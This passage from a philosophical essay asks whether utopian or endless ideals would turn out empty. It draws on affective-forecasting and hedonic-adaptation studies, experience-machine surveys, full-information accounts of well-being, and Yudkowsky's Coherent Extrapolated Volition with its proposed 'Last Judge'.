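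One cause is *focalism*, the tendency to forget how much else will be going on. In a 2000 study, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When fans first worked out how many hours they would spend on classes, meals and friends, their forecasts became more moderate, though still too extreme. The other cause that Wilson and Gilbert stress is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, especially if it is bad.

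Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the usual study design exaggerates the bias. Suppose you have just imagined your candidate losing an election, and researchers ask how happy you will be in general. You may think they mean how you will feel when you think about the loss. Days later, they ask how you are without mentioning the election, so your answer would describe your general happiness rather than the feeling you predicted.

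To test this, they surveyed students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. They analysed 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Both times, they asked a random half about their happiness in general and the other half about their happiness with Obama's victory, on a scale from 1 to 9. The wording made no difference to the forecasts (McCain supporters predicted about 3 either way), but it made a large difference to the answers after the election. Among students who reported their general happiness, McCain supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, and Obama supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy. Students who reported their happiness with the result gave ratings very close to their forecasts, though Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

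Another survey of 200 students supported the explanation. Of those who had answered the general question, 75% said they took it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the election. A study of 181 psychology students awaiting an exam grade tried to remove the confusion by first asking how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most of the students did worse than they expected. These students overestimated the damage to their general happiness by 1.94 points without the extra questions and by 0.63 points with them.

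Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate, in standard deviations, depended on what the researchers had asked and when:

| Question about the actual feeling | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argued that the meta-analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and included experiments meant to reduce the bias. When they recalculated the two figures in the bottom row, they got about 0.50 and 0.53, which would mean that people overestimate even their feelings about the event. They also disputed the label "delayed" for studies that asked people how they felt only two minutes later.

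Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered the last point with an experiment. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93, so two minutes can be long enough to count as a delay. They also replied that the figure of 0.50 depends on recoding a few studies without a consistent rule, and that the figure of 0.53, which leaves out the experiments meant to reduce the bias, has unstable statistical significance because there are only seven studies in that group. These complaints seem fair, but seven studies are also too few to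 establish that the bias is absent.

The dispute matters less for open-ended outcomes than for psychology, because it is mostly about whether people can predict how they will feel while thinking about an event. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much the event will affect their lives in general. Someone living in a successful utopia would spend most of her time on things like eating breakfast or playing the cello, not thinking about the absence of war. Levine and colleagues describe a diary study that shows how much feelings about an event can differ from everyday mood. A few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, participants felt intense anxiety and anger about the attacks, but their everyday moods were no different from their moods a few months before. When Mill asked himself whether the success of his reforms would bring him joy, he was asking about his reaction to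 the event. He could have learned very little from the answer about how he would feel on an ordinary day in the reformed world.

A group's average forecast can also be accurate when many of its members' forecasts are wrong. In the exam study, students' average forecast of how they would feel about the grade was nearly right, but the correlation between each student's forecast and later report was only 0.31. (The election study found 0.89, though much of that may come from pooling two groups who felt very differently about the winner.) The exam forecasts were inaccurate partly because a "lower grade than expected" could mean a B+ or a fail, and students had to make one forecast for both. Anyone who forecasts how they would feel in a utopia has the same problem on a larger scale, because "a world without scarcity" could describe many different lives.

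If the impact bias carried over to ideals, it would be a reason to doubt gloomy forecasts as well as rosy ones. McCain's supporters, whose candidate lost, predicted their feelings less accurately than Obama's did. Someone who pictures a permanent Chautauqua and thinks only of its lack of danger may be making the same mistake. But the bias may not carry over. A fan's feelings about a football match fade because the rest of life takes up their attention. An open-ended outcome would be the rest of life, so if everything in it had gone flat, there would be nothing else to distract anyone from that.

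### Repeating what one has enjoyed

Most pleasant things become less pleasant with repetition. Psychologists call this *satiation* or *hedonic decline*, and have measured it for many kinds of stimulus. It can come from the body, as when a person fills up on food, from changes in perception, or from people's reflections on how much they have already had. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Minnesota, finds that enjoyment falls steadily for some people, drops quickly at the start for others, and stays flat for a third group.

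People who know that enjoyment declines might still misjudge how much it declines. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies of this question, with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone went through a museum exhibit, a film or a video game once in full. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. In all three studies, those who repeated the experience enjoyed it more than the others predicted.

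This is compatible with satiation, because the two findings compare different things. Suppose a film gives someone 8 points of enjoyment the first time. She expects 5 from a second viewing and gets 7. Her enjoyment has fallen by 1, as we would expect from research on satiation, but she has also underestimated the second viewing by 2. O'Brien found that people underestimated repeat enjoyment even when it did fall. ISSEP's *Bored?*, an overview of his research, treats adaptation as sometimes existing only in the forecaster's mind.

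O'Brien then examined whether repetition is pleasant because the familiar is easy to take in or because there is more to notice. The evidence favoured the second explanation. People made a bigger mistake about complex things than about simple ones, and how much novelty they discovered on the repeat helped to explain the gap. As Chicago Booth summarises his view, a person who imagines repeating an experience just replays the first one in her head, which leaves out what she missed.

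The mistake also affects choices. In the last two studies, participants gave something up to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative. O'Brien designed those comparisons to favor the repeat, and he told The Citizen that "in many cases, the novel option is better" (*You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*).

This gives Fischer some support. When we imagine an immortal hearing the same opera for the hundredth time, we are probably replaying one performance, and real performances would have more in them. But the cause O'Brien identified also fits Gorman's view that a pursuit has a limited number of features that can interest a given person. If repeats are enjoyable because they still contain things to discover, each repeat leaves fewer to discover. Enjoying a second visit to a museum doesn't show that anything will be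 left to discover by the fiftieth. The people whose enjoyment stayed flat look more promising for an endless life, but an experiment covers very little time, and their enjoyment may have begun to fall the following week.

Gorman also hoped that an immortal could leave a pursuit for so long that it would become fresh again. Experiments in *Lost time undermines return behavior* (Hagen and O'Brien, 2025) suggest a practical obstacle. Time away from something people loved made them less inclined to return to it, though one might expect a longer absence to make them more eager. This finding concerns what people choose, and they may enjoy the thing as much as ever once they go back. So an immortal might never go back to the piano, even if she could love it again.

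### Getting used to good fortune

The most famous evidence that good fortune wears off is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 major lottery winners, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners' happiness ratings averaged 4.00, the comparison group's 3.82 and the paralysed people's 2.96. Gilbert later wrongly told a large audience that the winners and the paralysed people were equally happy after a year. Collins, in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*, quotes the correction that Gilbert published ten years after the talk.

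The remaining result is that winners were not clearly happier than people who hadn't won. They also took less pleasure in small things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast, as we would expect if Orwell was right that happiness depends on contrast. But the study was too small to be strong evidence. With 22 people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study would usually detect only a large effect. The researchers also didn't follow anyone over time, so they couldn't see whether a winner's happiness rose and then fell.

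Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, had much better data. They surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and analysed 3,362 responses from people who had won $277 million in total. They compared players only within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. They published their plan of analysis before seeing the answers. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so it didn't prompt people to think about their winnings.

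Life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 won. If the effect is proportional, a $500,000 prize adds about 0.19 standard deviations. That is a modest effect, smaller than Brickman and his colleagues could have detected. Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that it faded over the years they covered. Much of it seems to come from people being more satisfied with their finances. The effects on happiness and on an index of mental health were smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

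Whether people seem to get used to winning depends partly on what researchers ask them. The winners rated their lives somewhat higher than similar people with smaller prizes did, and continued to do so for a decade or more, but the two groups reported about the same level of happiness. Feeling empty involves both a mood and a judgment about one's life, and these results suggest that one can improve without the other, even among people with little to complain about. Any study that asks for a number is also hard to interpret, because a winner who rates her happiness at 7 before and after the draw may have gained nothing, or she may have raised her standard for a 7.

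A lottery prize is also a long way from an ideal, since winners still have to deal with illness, work and relatives. The study is good evidence against the claim, assumed in some arguments against utopia, that people *always* return to their starting level of well-being. It doesn't show how people would react if most of their troubles were removed at once, because no prize has ever done that.

### Whether people really refuse the machine

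Some forecasts are hard to separate from judgements of value. Nozick expected his readers to refuse a lifetime in the experience machine, and he took the refusal to show that they cared about more than experience. But it might show only that they preferred the life they already had, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. Two philosophers have tested for this bias with surveys that vary the imagined person's starting situation.

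Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. He told one group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay connected. He told another that they were really rich artists in Monaco, and half chose to stay. He told a third only that their real life was quite unlike the one they knew, and 46% chose to stay. Far more of the students should have left if contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick thought.

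Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of students turned down something close to Nozick's original offer. He then wrote a version intended to remove people's preference for the familiar. In it, a stranger discovers that he has spent about half his life in a machine, switching in and out without noticing, and that most of his best times happened inside. He must now choose between the machine and reality for good. In this version, 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

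These surveys weaken the argument that people's refusal to enter the machine shows the value of reality, because far fewer people refuse when choosing the machine doesn't mean leaving their normal life. But they don't show that people value only experience. In De Brigard's version, the familiar life is the one in the machine, so status quo bias should keep people there. Yet more than half of the students who were told nothing about their real life chose to leave everything they remembered for it. Somebody might do that out of curiosity, but a person who cared only about pleasant experience probably wouldn't. Even the prisoners might give reality some weight, since a person can value truth but value staying out of prison more. De Brigard's groups were small, and all of these answers were hypothetical.

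The status quo problem also applies beyond the experience machine, because pursuing nearly any ideal means leaving a familiar life. When people say that a proposed utopia sounds empty, they may be reacting partly to its emptiness and partly to its unfamiliarity. De Brigard's method can help separate the two. A person can imagine having always lived in the utopia and ask whether she would leave it for a world like ours, with its diseases and deadlines. If she wouldn't, her original reluctance probably came from having to leave the life she knew rather than from a judgement about the utopia.

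### Paying for a day in another life

L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches something that could not be known without it and changes what the person cares about. Becoming a parent is a common example. In 2018, Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli asked people how they would weigh six considerations in deciding whether to have a child. Because what being a parent would feel like came only fourth, Reuter and Messerli concluded that it matters less to such choices than Paul supposes.

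*Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021) proposes a different explanation, the *evaluability bias*. People tend to give weight to what they can assess, which may not be what they most care about. Someone who knows nothing about gemstones will choose a diamond by its size and pay too much for a cloudy one, though he would care about clarity if he could judge it. Similarly, prospective parents might focus on the cost of a child because they can estimate it.

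The researchers put Reuter and Messerli's questions to 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and got the same order. On a scale from 0 to 10, discussing the decision with one's partner averaged 9.27, costs 8.95, fit with life goals 8.70 and what parenthood would feel like 8.01. They then asked participants to imagine that they could visit a possible future for 24 hours, experience being a parent to their own child, and return with vivid memories and no time lost. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, most of them to find out what it is like, and 91% of those who would go would pay. The median offer was $150. The mean was $137,450, but one participant's offer of $10 million would account for most of that.

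People who were less certain about having children were more interested in the preview. Of those who leaned towards having children but weren't sure, 96% would take it, compared with 47% of those who were certain they didn't want any. This is the best evidence in the study, because interest in time travel itself would not obviously depend on how undecided a person was about children. It is less clear that the evaluability bias explains the ratings. An average of 8.01 out of 10 is not a low weight, and the preview was hypothetical, so nobody could rate the considerations again after it. Chituc and colleagues suggest better tests, such as asking people who already have one child. They should be less interested in a preview of parenthood if people want it for the missing information.

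People could easily make the diamond buyer's mistake with ideals. We can count the diseases a utopia would abolish and the years it would add to a life, but it is much harder to judge how a Wednesday there would feel in the four-hundredth year. People may therefore leave that feeling out of their comparison without deciding that it is unimportant. Chituc and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang. People choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 and a tedious one at $70,000 overestimated how much the salary difference would affect their happiness, because money is easier to compare than tedium.

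A one-day preview might correct the omission, but it may be too short. James was spellbound for the whole week he spent at Chautauqua. Parenthood also changes what people care about, and if that takes months, the visitor would still be judging a parent's life by a non-parent's standards. Such changes are hard to study. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that transformative experiences are hard to produce in a laboratory, with psychedelic drugs a notable exception, and that capturing lasting changes may require following people for years.

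### From twenty years to for ever

The longest of these studies reached people 22 years after the event, and O'Brien's measured a second visit to a museum. Even the Swedish results are only weak evidence about the distant future. If the benefit of winning halved every hundred years, it would shrink by about 11% between the fifth year and the twenty-second, which is too small a change to detect in an effect that was modest to begin with. After a thousand years, less than a thousandth of it would be left. No survey of living people could distinguish a benefit that fades this slowly from one that lasts for ever.

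The experiments give firmer guidance about how much to trust a confident forecast. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the average correlation between predicted and experienced emotion was 0.28. At that correlation, a person whose forecast is two standard deviations more cheerful than average should expect to end up only about 0.56 standard deviations (0.28 × 2) happier than average, and a person whose forecast is equally gloomy should expect to end up only that much less happy. This correction brings both forecasts closer to the average, but the average is unknown for a world that nobody has lived in. It could be so low that even the cheerful forecaster would be miserable, though a little less so than most people.

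People also make errors in both directions. They expect too much joy from a victory and too much misery from a defeat, and they expect repetition to be duller than it is. A critic of utopia who cites the first error as evidence that paradise would disappoint has to explain why the other two don't make his own prediction too bleak. These studies are therefore a reason to be less confident in forecasts about ideals, including the forecast that they would turn out empty.

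Almost all of them also measured how people felt. If Lindqvist and colleagues had surveyed Peer, he would have scored near the top of every scale, and they would have been right to record that. But their survey did not measure whether 200,000 table legs are worth making.

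## Could a fully informed version of oneself judge in advance?

Someone who had lived Peer's life and several others could at least compare them, whereas no survey of happiness could show whether his table legs are worth making. Mill meant his judges of higher and lower pleasures to be people of this sort. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or nearly all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. If a satisfied pig disagrees, Mill discounts its opinion because it knows only the lower pleasures.

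Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures abandon them for the lower. He replied that the capacity for nobler feelings is easily lost, so these people can no longer enjoy what they gave up. That may be true of a lawyer who hasn't read a novel in twenty years. But someone who favors permanent bliss could likewise dismiss every judge who got tired of it, by saying they had lost the capacity to enjoy it.

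The bigger difficulty is that nobody has lived both an ordinary life and a thousand years of bliss, so nobody can compare them from experience. Some later philosophers therefore replaced Mill's panel of judges with an imaginary, fully informed version of you.

### What the informed self would want

According to a *full-information account*, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. In Peter Railton's account (1986), the informed self knows everything about your circumstances and psychology, grasps it vividly, and makes no errors of reasoning. Your good is what this self would want your *actual* self to want.

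Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton considers what the informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want for himself, because the two need different things. For example, a fully informed Lonnie has no use for a guidebook, but he would want the ignorant Lonnie to buy one.

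On this account, a fully informed reformer would know what Mill did not in 1826, namely how an ordinary day feels in the reformed world and whether it still feels that way after four hundred years. If she would advise her actual self to aim for something else, she would have shown that the ideal is empty before anyone had to live it. For a desire theorist like Railton, her advice determines what is good for her actual self. A list theorist would treat it only as evidence, since even an informed person might fail to care about something valuable.

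A fully informed self would need vivid knowledge, because people can know a fact without being moved by it. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man who knows that giving away $10,000 would probably save several lives but is still inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away. Imagination may not give a person vivid knowledge of a life unlike any she has known, and she may need to live it.

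### Can one mind know two incompatible lives?

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argue that no single mind could have all the first-hand knowledge that the account requires. (Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, counts both among the forerunners of L. A. Paul's idea of that name.)

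Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, uses ice cream to explain the problem. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach has the same tastes whichever she eats. But someone choosing between a life of attending closely to other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

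Sobel considers how the advisor might get her knowledge. If she only reads descriptions, she misses whatever a person can learn only by living the life. If she instead lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, she never experiences a life as someone who had lived only that one would. An advisor who arrives in a peaceful utopia straight from a war will feel relief every morning, like Orwell's man whose toothache has stopped. People born there have nothing to be relieved about, so she is poorly placed to notice if their peace is dull without the contrast.

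The order in which a fully informed self lives the lives may also change her verdict. In an invented example, a quiet town is worth 6 to her if she comes to it fresh and a life of adventure is worth 5, but she enjoys whichever life comes second 20% less because the first has left her jaded. If she starts with the town, she scores it 6 and adventure 4, and recommends the town. If she starts with adventure, she scores it 5 and the town 4.8, and recommends adventure. She could correct for this by averaging over both orders, which gives the town 5.4 and adventure 4.5. But averaging works here only because the distortion is simple and the fresh values are given. With ten lives there are 3,628,800 orders, and a life among monks might change what she thinks counts as a distortion.

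Amnesia looks like a way out. The advisor forgets each life before the next begins, lives it as its owner would, and gets all her memories back at the end. This solves the problem of contrast, but it leaves her with a set of opinions that may conflict. As a monk she thought adventure shallow, and as an adventurer she pitied monks. She could let each past self vote, but voting need not produce a winner. Suppose there are three lives, and each past self ranks her own first:

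| While living | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | A | B | C |
| Life B | B | C | A |
| Life C | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which makes the majority preference a cycle. The fully informed self has already had every relevant experience, so more experience won't resolve the cycle.

These arguments are strong against an advisor who must never err and must rank every possible life, though Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. A defender can also require less of the advisor. Her comparisons can be imprecise, as people's comparisons of ice cream flavours are, and if some informed selves choose A while others choose B, perhaps neither life is better. Someone worried about emptiness mostly needs to know whether an aim is worthless, not which of two very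 good lives is better. A truly empty life might rank near the bottom for everyone except the person living it. That exception is a problem, because the person living a life like Peer's is the only judge who knows it from the inside.

### Would less information do?

Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account in which the advisor knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This standard is useful for everyday mistakes. By this standard, Mill should have disregarded the "No!" he gave in the autumn of 1826, since he was in no state to judge anything.

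Judging from the information available now is much less useful for an open-ended outcome, because nobody has information about its four-hundredth year. A calm, well-read person in 2026 is nearly as ignorant of that year as a distressed one. It is also odd to define a person's good by limited information. On that definition, milk could be good for Lonnie until doctors discovered that it was bad for him. Their discovery would then have changed what was good for him, when it should only have revealed it.

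Rosati also objects that even a coherent advisor might have no authority over us. In Norlin's example, a tactless person has no empathy for the friends she upsets. Her advisor needs some empathy to understand how her remarks affect them, and so may want her to be kinder. But the tactless person doesn't share the feelings behind this advice and may not see why she should follow it, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

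In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to a related charge, that the account can't handle questions about what kind of person to be because it identifies people with their current motives. He argues that a person's ideals are part of her motives. A tactless person may already wish she were kinder, and then the advice comes from something she cares about. The reply is weaker for someone who has never had such a wish. If an advisor back from a century of bliss reports that friendship stops mattering there, a person who loves her friends may take this as a sign that the century changed her advisor for the worse.

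### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch (2005) asks why someone who thinks that value depends on our attitudes would want to improve those attitudes first. We charge a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a low battery may make it show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a low battery would do no harm. Likewise, it makes sense to consult an informed self if she is better at detecting value that exists independently of our attitudes. But if things are good because we want them, our present wants can't be mistaken about what is good.

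Sobel attacked full-information accounts, but his book *From Valuing to Value* (2016) defends subjectivism, the view that value depends on attitudes such as desire. He answers Enoch that a subjectivist should care about what people want when they understand what the object really is. A man who lifts a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, has no desire for what is in the glass. Telling him the truth only connects his desire with what he is about to drink, without improving the desire to meet an outside standard.

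A person who wants paradise because she imagines being delighted in it, when she would in fact be miserable, doesn't want the paradise she would actually get. This is a good reason to correct false pictures of utopia. Correcting them helps less when she has all the facts and her wants still conflict. *On the limits of idealized values* lists some other problems that people expect idealisation to fix, such as a sadistic wish the person is ashamed of or a clash between two moral intuitions. Fixing these requires deciding which part of the person should win, and a more accurate picture of the world doesn't settle that.

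### Different procedures, different verdicts

Carlsmith argues that this decision has no privileged answer. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns that compute something the ordinary Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and probably not conscious. The alternative is a field of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing it would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious, or he may have become alien to the Joe he started as.

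Suppose that people who spend time in an experience machine that produces bliss usually come to think it the highest good, because its rewards are so strong. Your idealised self's advice may then depend on whether she has tried it, and either version of her would have a good explanation of why the other is wrong. If she has tried it, she will recommend it and say that she has learned how good it is. If she hasn't, she may recommend staying out and regard its users as addicts.

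Full information is the most natural candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, but the order in which a person learns the facts may matter here too. And if facts alone can't settle what that person should want now, Carlsmith sees no reason why *all* the facts would.

Another possibility is to use whatever procedure the person actually favours. But people are often as divided about this as about everything else, and some would choose badly. Someone might prefer to lock in his beliefs early and never learn anything that disturbed them. Objecting that he would choose differently if he were better informed is circular, because the idealised self would then be choosing the procedure that defines it. A brainwashed convert would also approve of the process that converted him, so Carlsmith concludes that this kind of self-approval is too easy to get. Adding checks, such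 as having ten copies of you reflect for a thousand years, doesn't help either, because you can always ask why it wasn't a hundred copies or a billion years.

Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that the procedures might all converge on the same answer, but nobody knows whether they would. The second is that we might tolerate some vagueness, as we do about who counts as bald. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that this would be a mistake. The second reply supports a modest use of the method. If a person imagines herself better informed in a dozen different ways and every version finds a target pointless, she has a strong reason to drop it. The versions are more likely to disagree about permanent bliss, partly because some of the procedures would include a brief experience of it.

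Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values to some extent, and that a hypothetical self has only the authority they choose to give it. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. His conclusion also gives little comfort to someone who fears her ideal will prove empty and wants to know whether choosing it would be a mistake. One of his readers suggested a more practical approach, in which a person improves her judgement in small steps and checks each before taking the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable, and it at least avoids leaving the decision to a vastly more intelligent self who would be a stranger to her.

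### Setting a target by extrapolation

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using an idealisation procedure to set a target for everyone. He was asking what a superintelligent machine should try to bring about, and he distrusted any list of principles its programmers might write. Under his proposal, the machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes agreed. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary that Yudkowsky edited with others, restates the conditions to include knowing everything the machine knows and having perfect self-knowledge.

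In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Harder cases involve three problems. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

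Regret is central to the proposal. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a future in which humanity spends eternity wishing that the programmers had done something else, so the machine would look for predictable horror later and change course now. He also wanted it to be slow to say yes and quick to hear no. If our distant descendants will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. (Two days after writing this he decided that such rules might belong in the resulting society and not in the procedure that starts it, and he left the correction in the text.)

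The asymmetry fits the worry about emptiness, since a warning that people will regret a target can be useful even when nobody can say what would be better. But it doesn't always produce a decision. Galaxy Joe's warning against the puppies would count for a lot and his praise of the mirrors for very little, so the ordinary Joe might end up with neither.

Carlsmith's problem of rival procedures also arises here. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as we end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But someone worried about empty ideals wants to know whether a result that is best by its own standard would be nice to live in.

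### What a final reviewer could see

As a possible safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. The judge may stop the process but not steer it. Yudkowsky would allow perhaps three attempts at a procedure before concluding that the designers were incompetent. Choosing among three outcomes gives the designers about 1.6 bits (log₂3) of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits and let them come close to picking the future they liked. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary.

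Such a judge could easily catch some failures, such as residents in agony or a world with no residents at all. Widespread boredom wouldn't be much harder to find. If residents are visibly miserable a tenth of the time and the judge inspects 44 moments at random, the chance of seeing no misery is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

Random inspection is impossible for an endless future, however, because no method can pick from infinitely many years with equal probability. No matter how many years the judge inspects, boredom might set in after the latest one. The judge could assess the years beyond it only by relying on a prediction about the whole future, and the verdict would then depend mostly on that prediction.

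Contented emptiness is harder still to judge, and observing the life more often doesn't help. A judge who visited Peer's workshop would see a happy man making furniture legs. To notice anything wrong, the judge would need to know that nobody uses the legs and that a program chose the hobby, and would also need a view about whether those facts matter. Two judges with the same information could disagree because one is a hedonist and the other agrees with Wolf.

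Yudkowsky himself gives such a case, in which a future civilisation decides that it has no right to push infants towards becoming adults, and gives each a private universe in which to develop some other way. The judge sees weeping parents but also reads wise-sounding arguments that this is right. Yudkowsky strongly expects that this won't happen, but says that he wouldn't get ten such questions all right. The judge would probably do no better, and has to give a single answer for the whole future.

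### When a better future looks worse

Even a gut reaction may mislead the judge. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be horrified that the federal government had imposed racial equality on the states, and he thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He concludes that something about a much better future is certain to horrify us too, *because* it will be better. He then asks whether, if so, the past should have a veto over the future.

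The argument makes repulsion weaker evidence that a future is bad, but it doesn't make repulsion evidence that the future is good. This matters because anyone can defend a terrible plan by saying that progress always shocks people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future is equally likely to be better or worse than the present, and that 95% of worse futures would repel the judge. If only 20% of better futures would repel the judge, a repelled judge should be about 83% confident that this future is worse. If 80% of better futures would, the judge should be about 54% confident. That confidence falls below half only if better futures are more likely to repel the judge than worse ones, which nobody has given a reason to believe.

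It also matters who the judge is. Enslaved people in 1800 would have found parts of America in 2000 shocking, but probably not the end of slavery. So the example may show more about how people see the loss of their own privileges than about how the past sees the future. A panel that included the people who are now worst off would be less likely to veto an improvement for bad reasons.

In a later essay, Yudkowsky imagined a future that spreads science by hiding the textbooks and making people earn the knowledge through trials and rituals. The idea offended his principles, but he found it surprisingly attractive. The economist Robin Hanson told him to treat the attraction as evidence against the principles, and Yudkowsky replied that he had. Another reader wrote that he would be "disgusted and afraid" to wake up in a world where sexual fidelity had disappeared. In a later exchange, he said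 he had been in open relationships for a couple of months and liked them, though he wondered whether he was telling himself a self-congratulatory story. His disgust had been a bad forecast of how he would feel, but it is less clear whether it was also a bad judgement, because he had changed by the time he reconsidered it.

Empty futures may not be frightening. A utopia designed to please present tastes would shock very few people, and a judge might approve of it after a delightful visit, as James would have approved of Chautauqua on any day before he left.

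## Can one choose rationally what one cannot yet evaluate?

James could leave Chautauqua and compare it with the world outside. Someone deciding whether to enter a permanent utopia might never get that chance, and she can't consult a fully informed version of herself. She has to choose using what she already knows, which the philosopher L. A. Paul argues isn't enough for some choices.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would permanently give you immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. Your friends, who used to live much as you do, have all accepted. They drink the blood of cows and chickens and love their new lives. They tell you that life has a meaning and purpose it never had before, but "you have to be a vampire to know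 what it's like". Should you accept?

Most people would try to imagine both futures and pick the better one. Paul calls the value of what an outcome is like to live through its *subjective value*, which for her includes more than pleasure. In a simplified form, adapted from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, her argument goes:

1. You cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one.
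2. If you don't know what an outcome is like, you can't rationally judge its subjective value.
3. If you can't judge an outcome's subjective value, you can't rationally compare it with the alternatives on that basis.
4. So you can't rationally decide whether to become a vampire by considering what it would be like.

In a review of Paul's book, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2015) points out that she allows rational choices on grounds other than what an experience would be like, such as thinking it immoral to be a vampire. But she believes that people want to make their biggest personal decisions by considering what their lives would be like, and that some real decisions resemble the vampire's offer. A man who has been deaf from birth, and has built his life around the Deaf community, can't know what hearing would be like for him before he gets a cochlear implant. A tourist who has never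 eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive, can't know what it tastes like either. She can decide by tossing a coin, because she risks only a bad breakfast. Someone choosing an open-ended outcome may know as little as the tourist but have far more at stake.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, notes that the argument does not work against some versions of decision theory. On one version, a choice is rational if it has the highest expected value given the person's own beliefs and values, however she came to make it. If you expect rain and hate getting wet, it is rational to take an umbrella, even if you take it only because Mary Poppins would. We can use this version to assess a person's choice even if she doesn't know her own values, but it is little help to someone who is still deciding and needs something to reason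 from.

### Learning an experience's value from outside

Most critics reject step 2. Dougherty and colleagues argue that knowing what an experience is like is different from knowing how good it is. In their example, a funfair has a Mystery Closet, where visitors have an experience that almost nobody has had before entering. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what will happen to her, but she has excellent evidence that she will be glad of it. Likewise, few of us know what extreme torture is like, but we all have good reason to avoid it.

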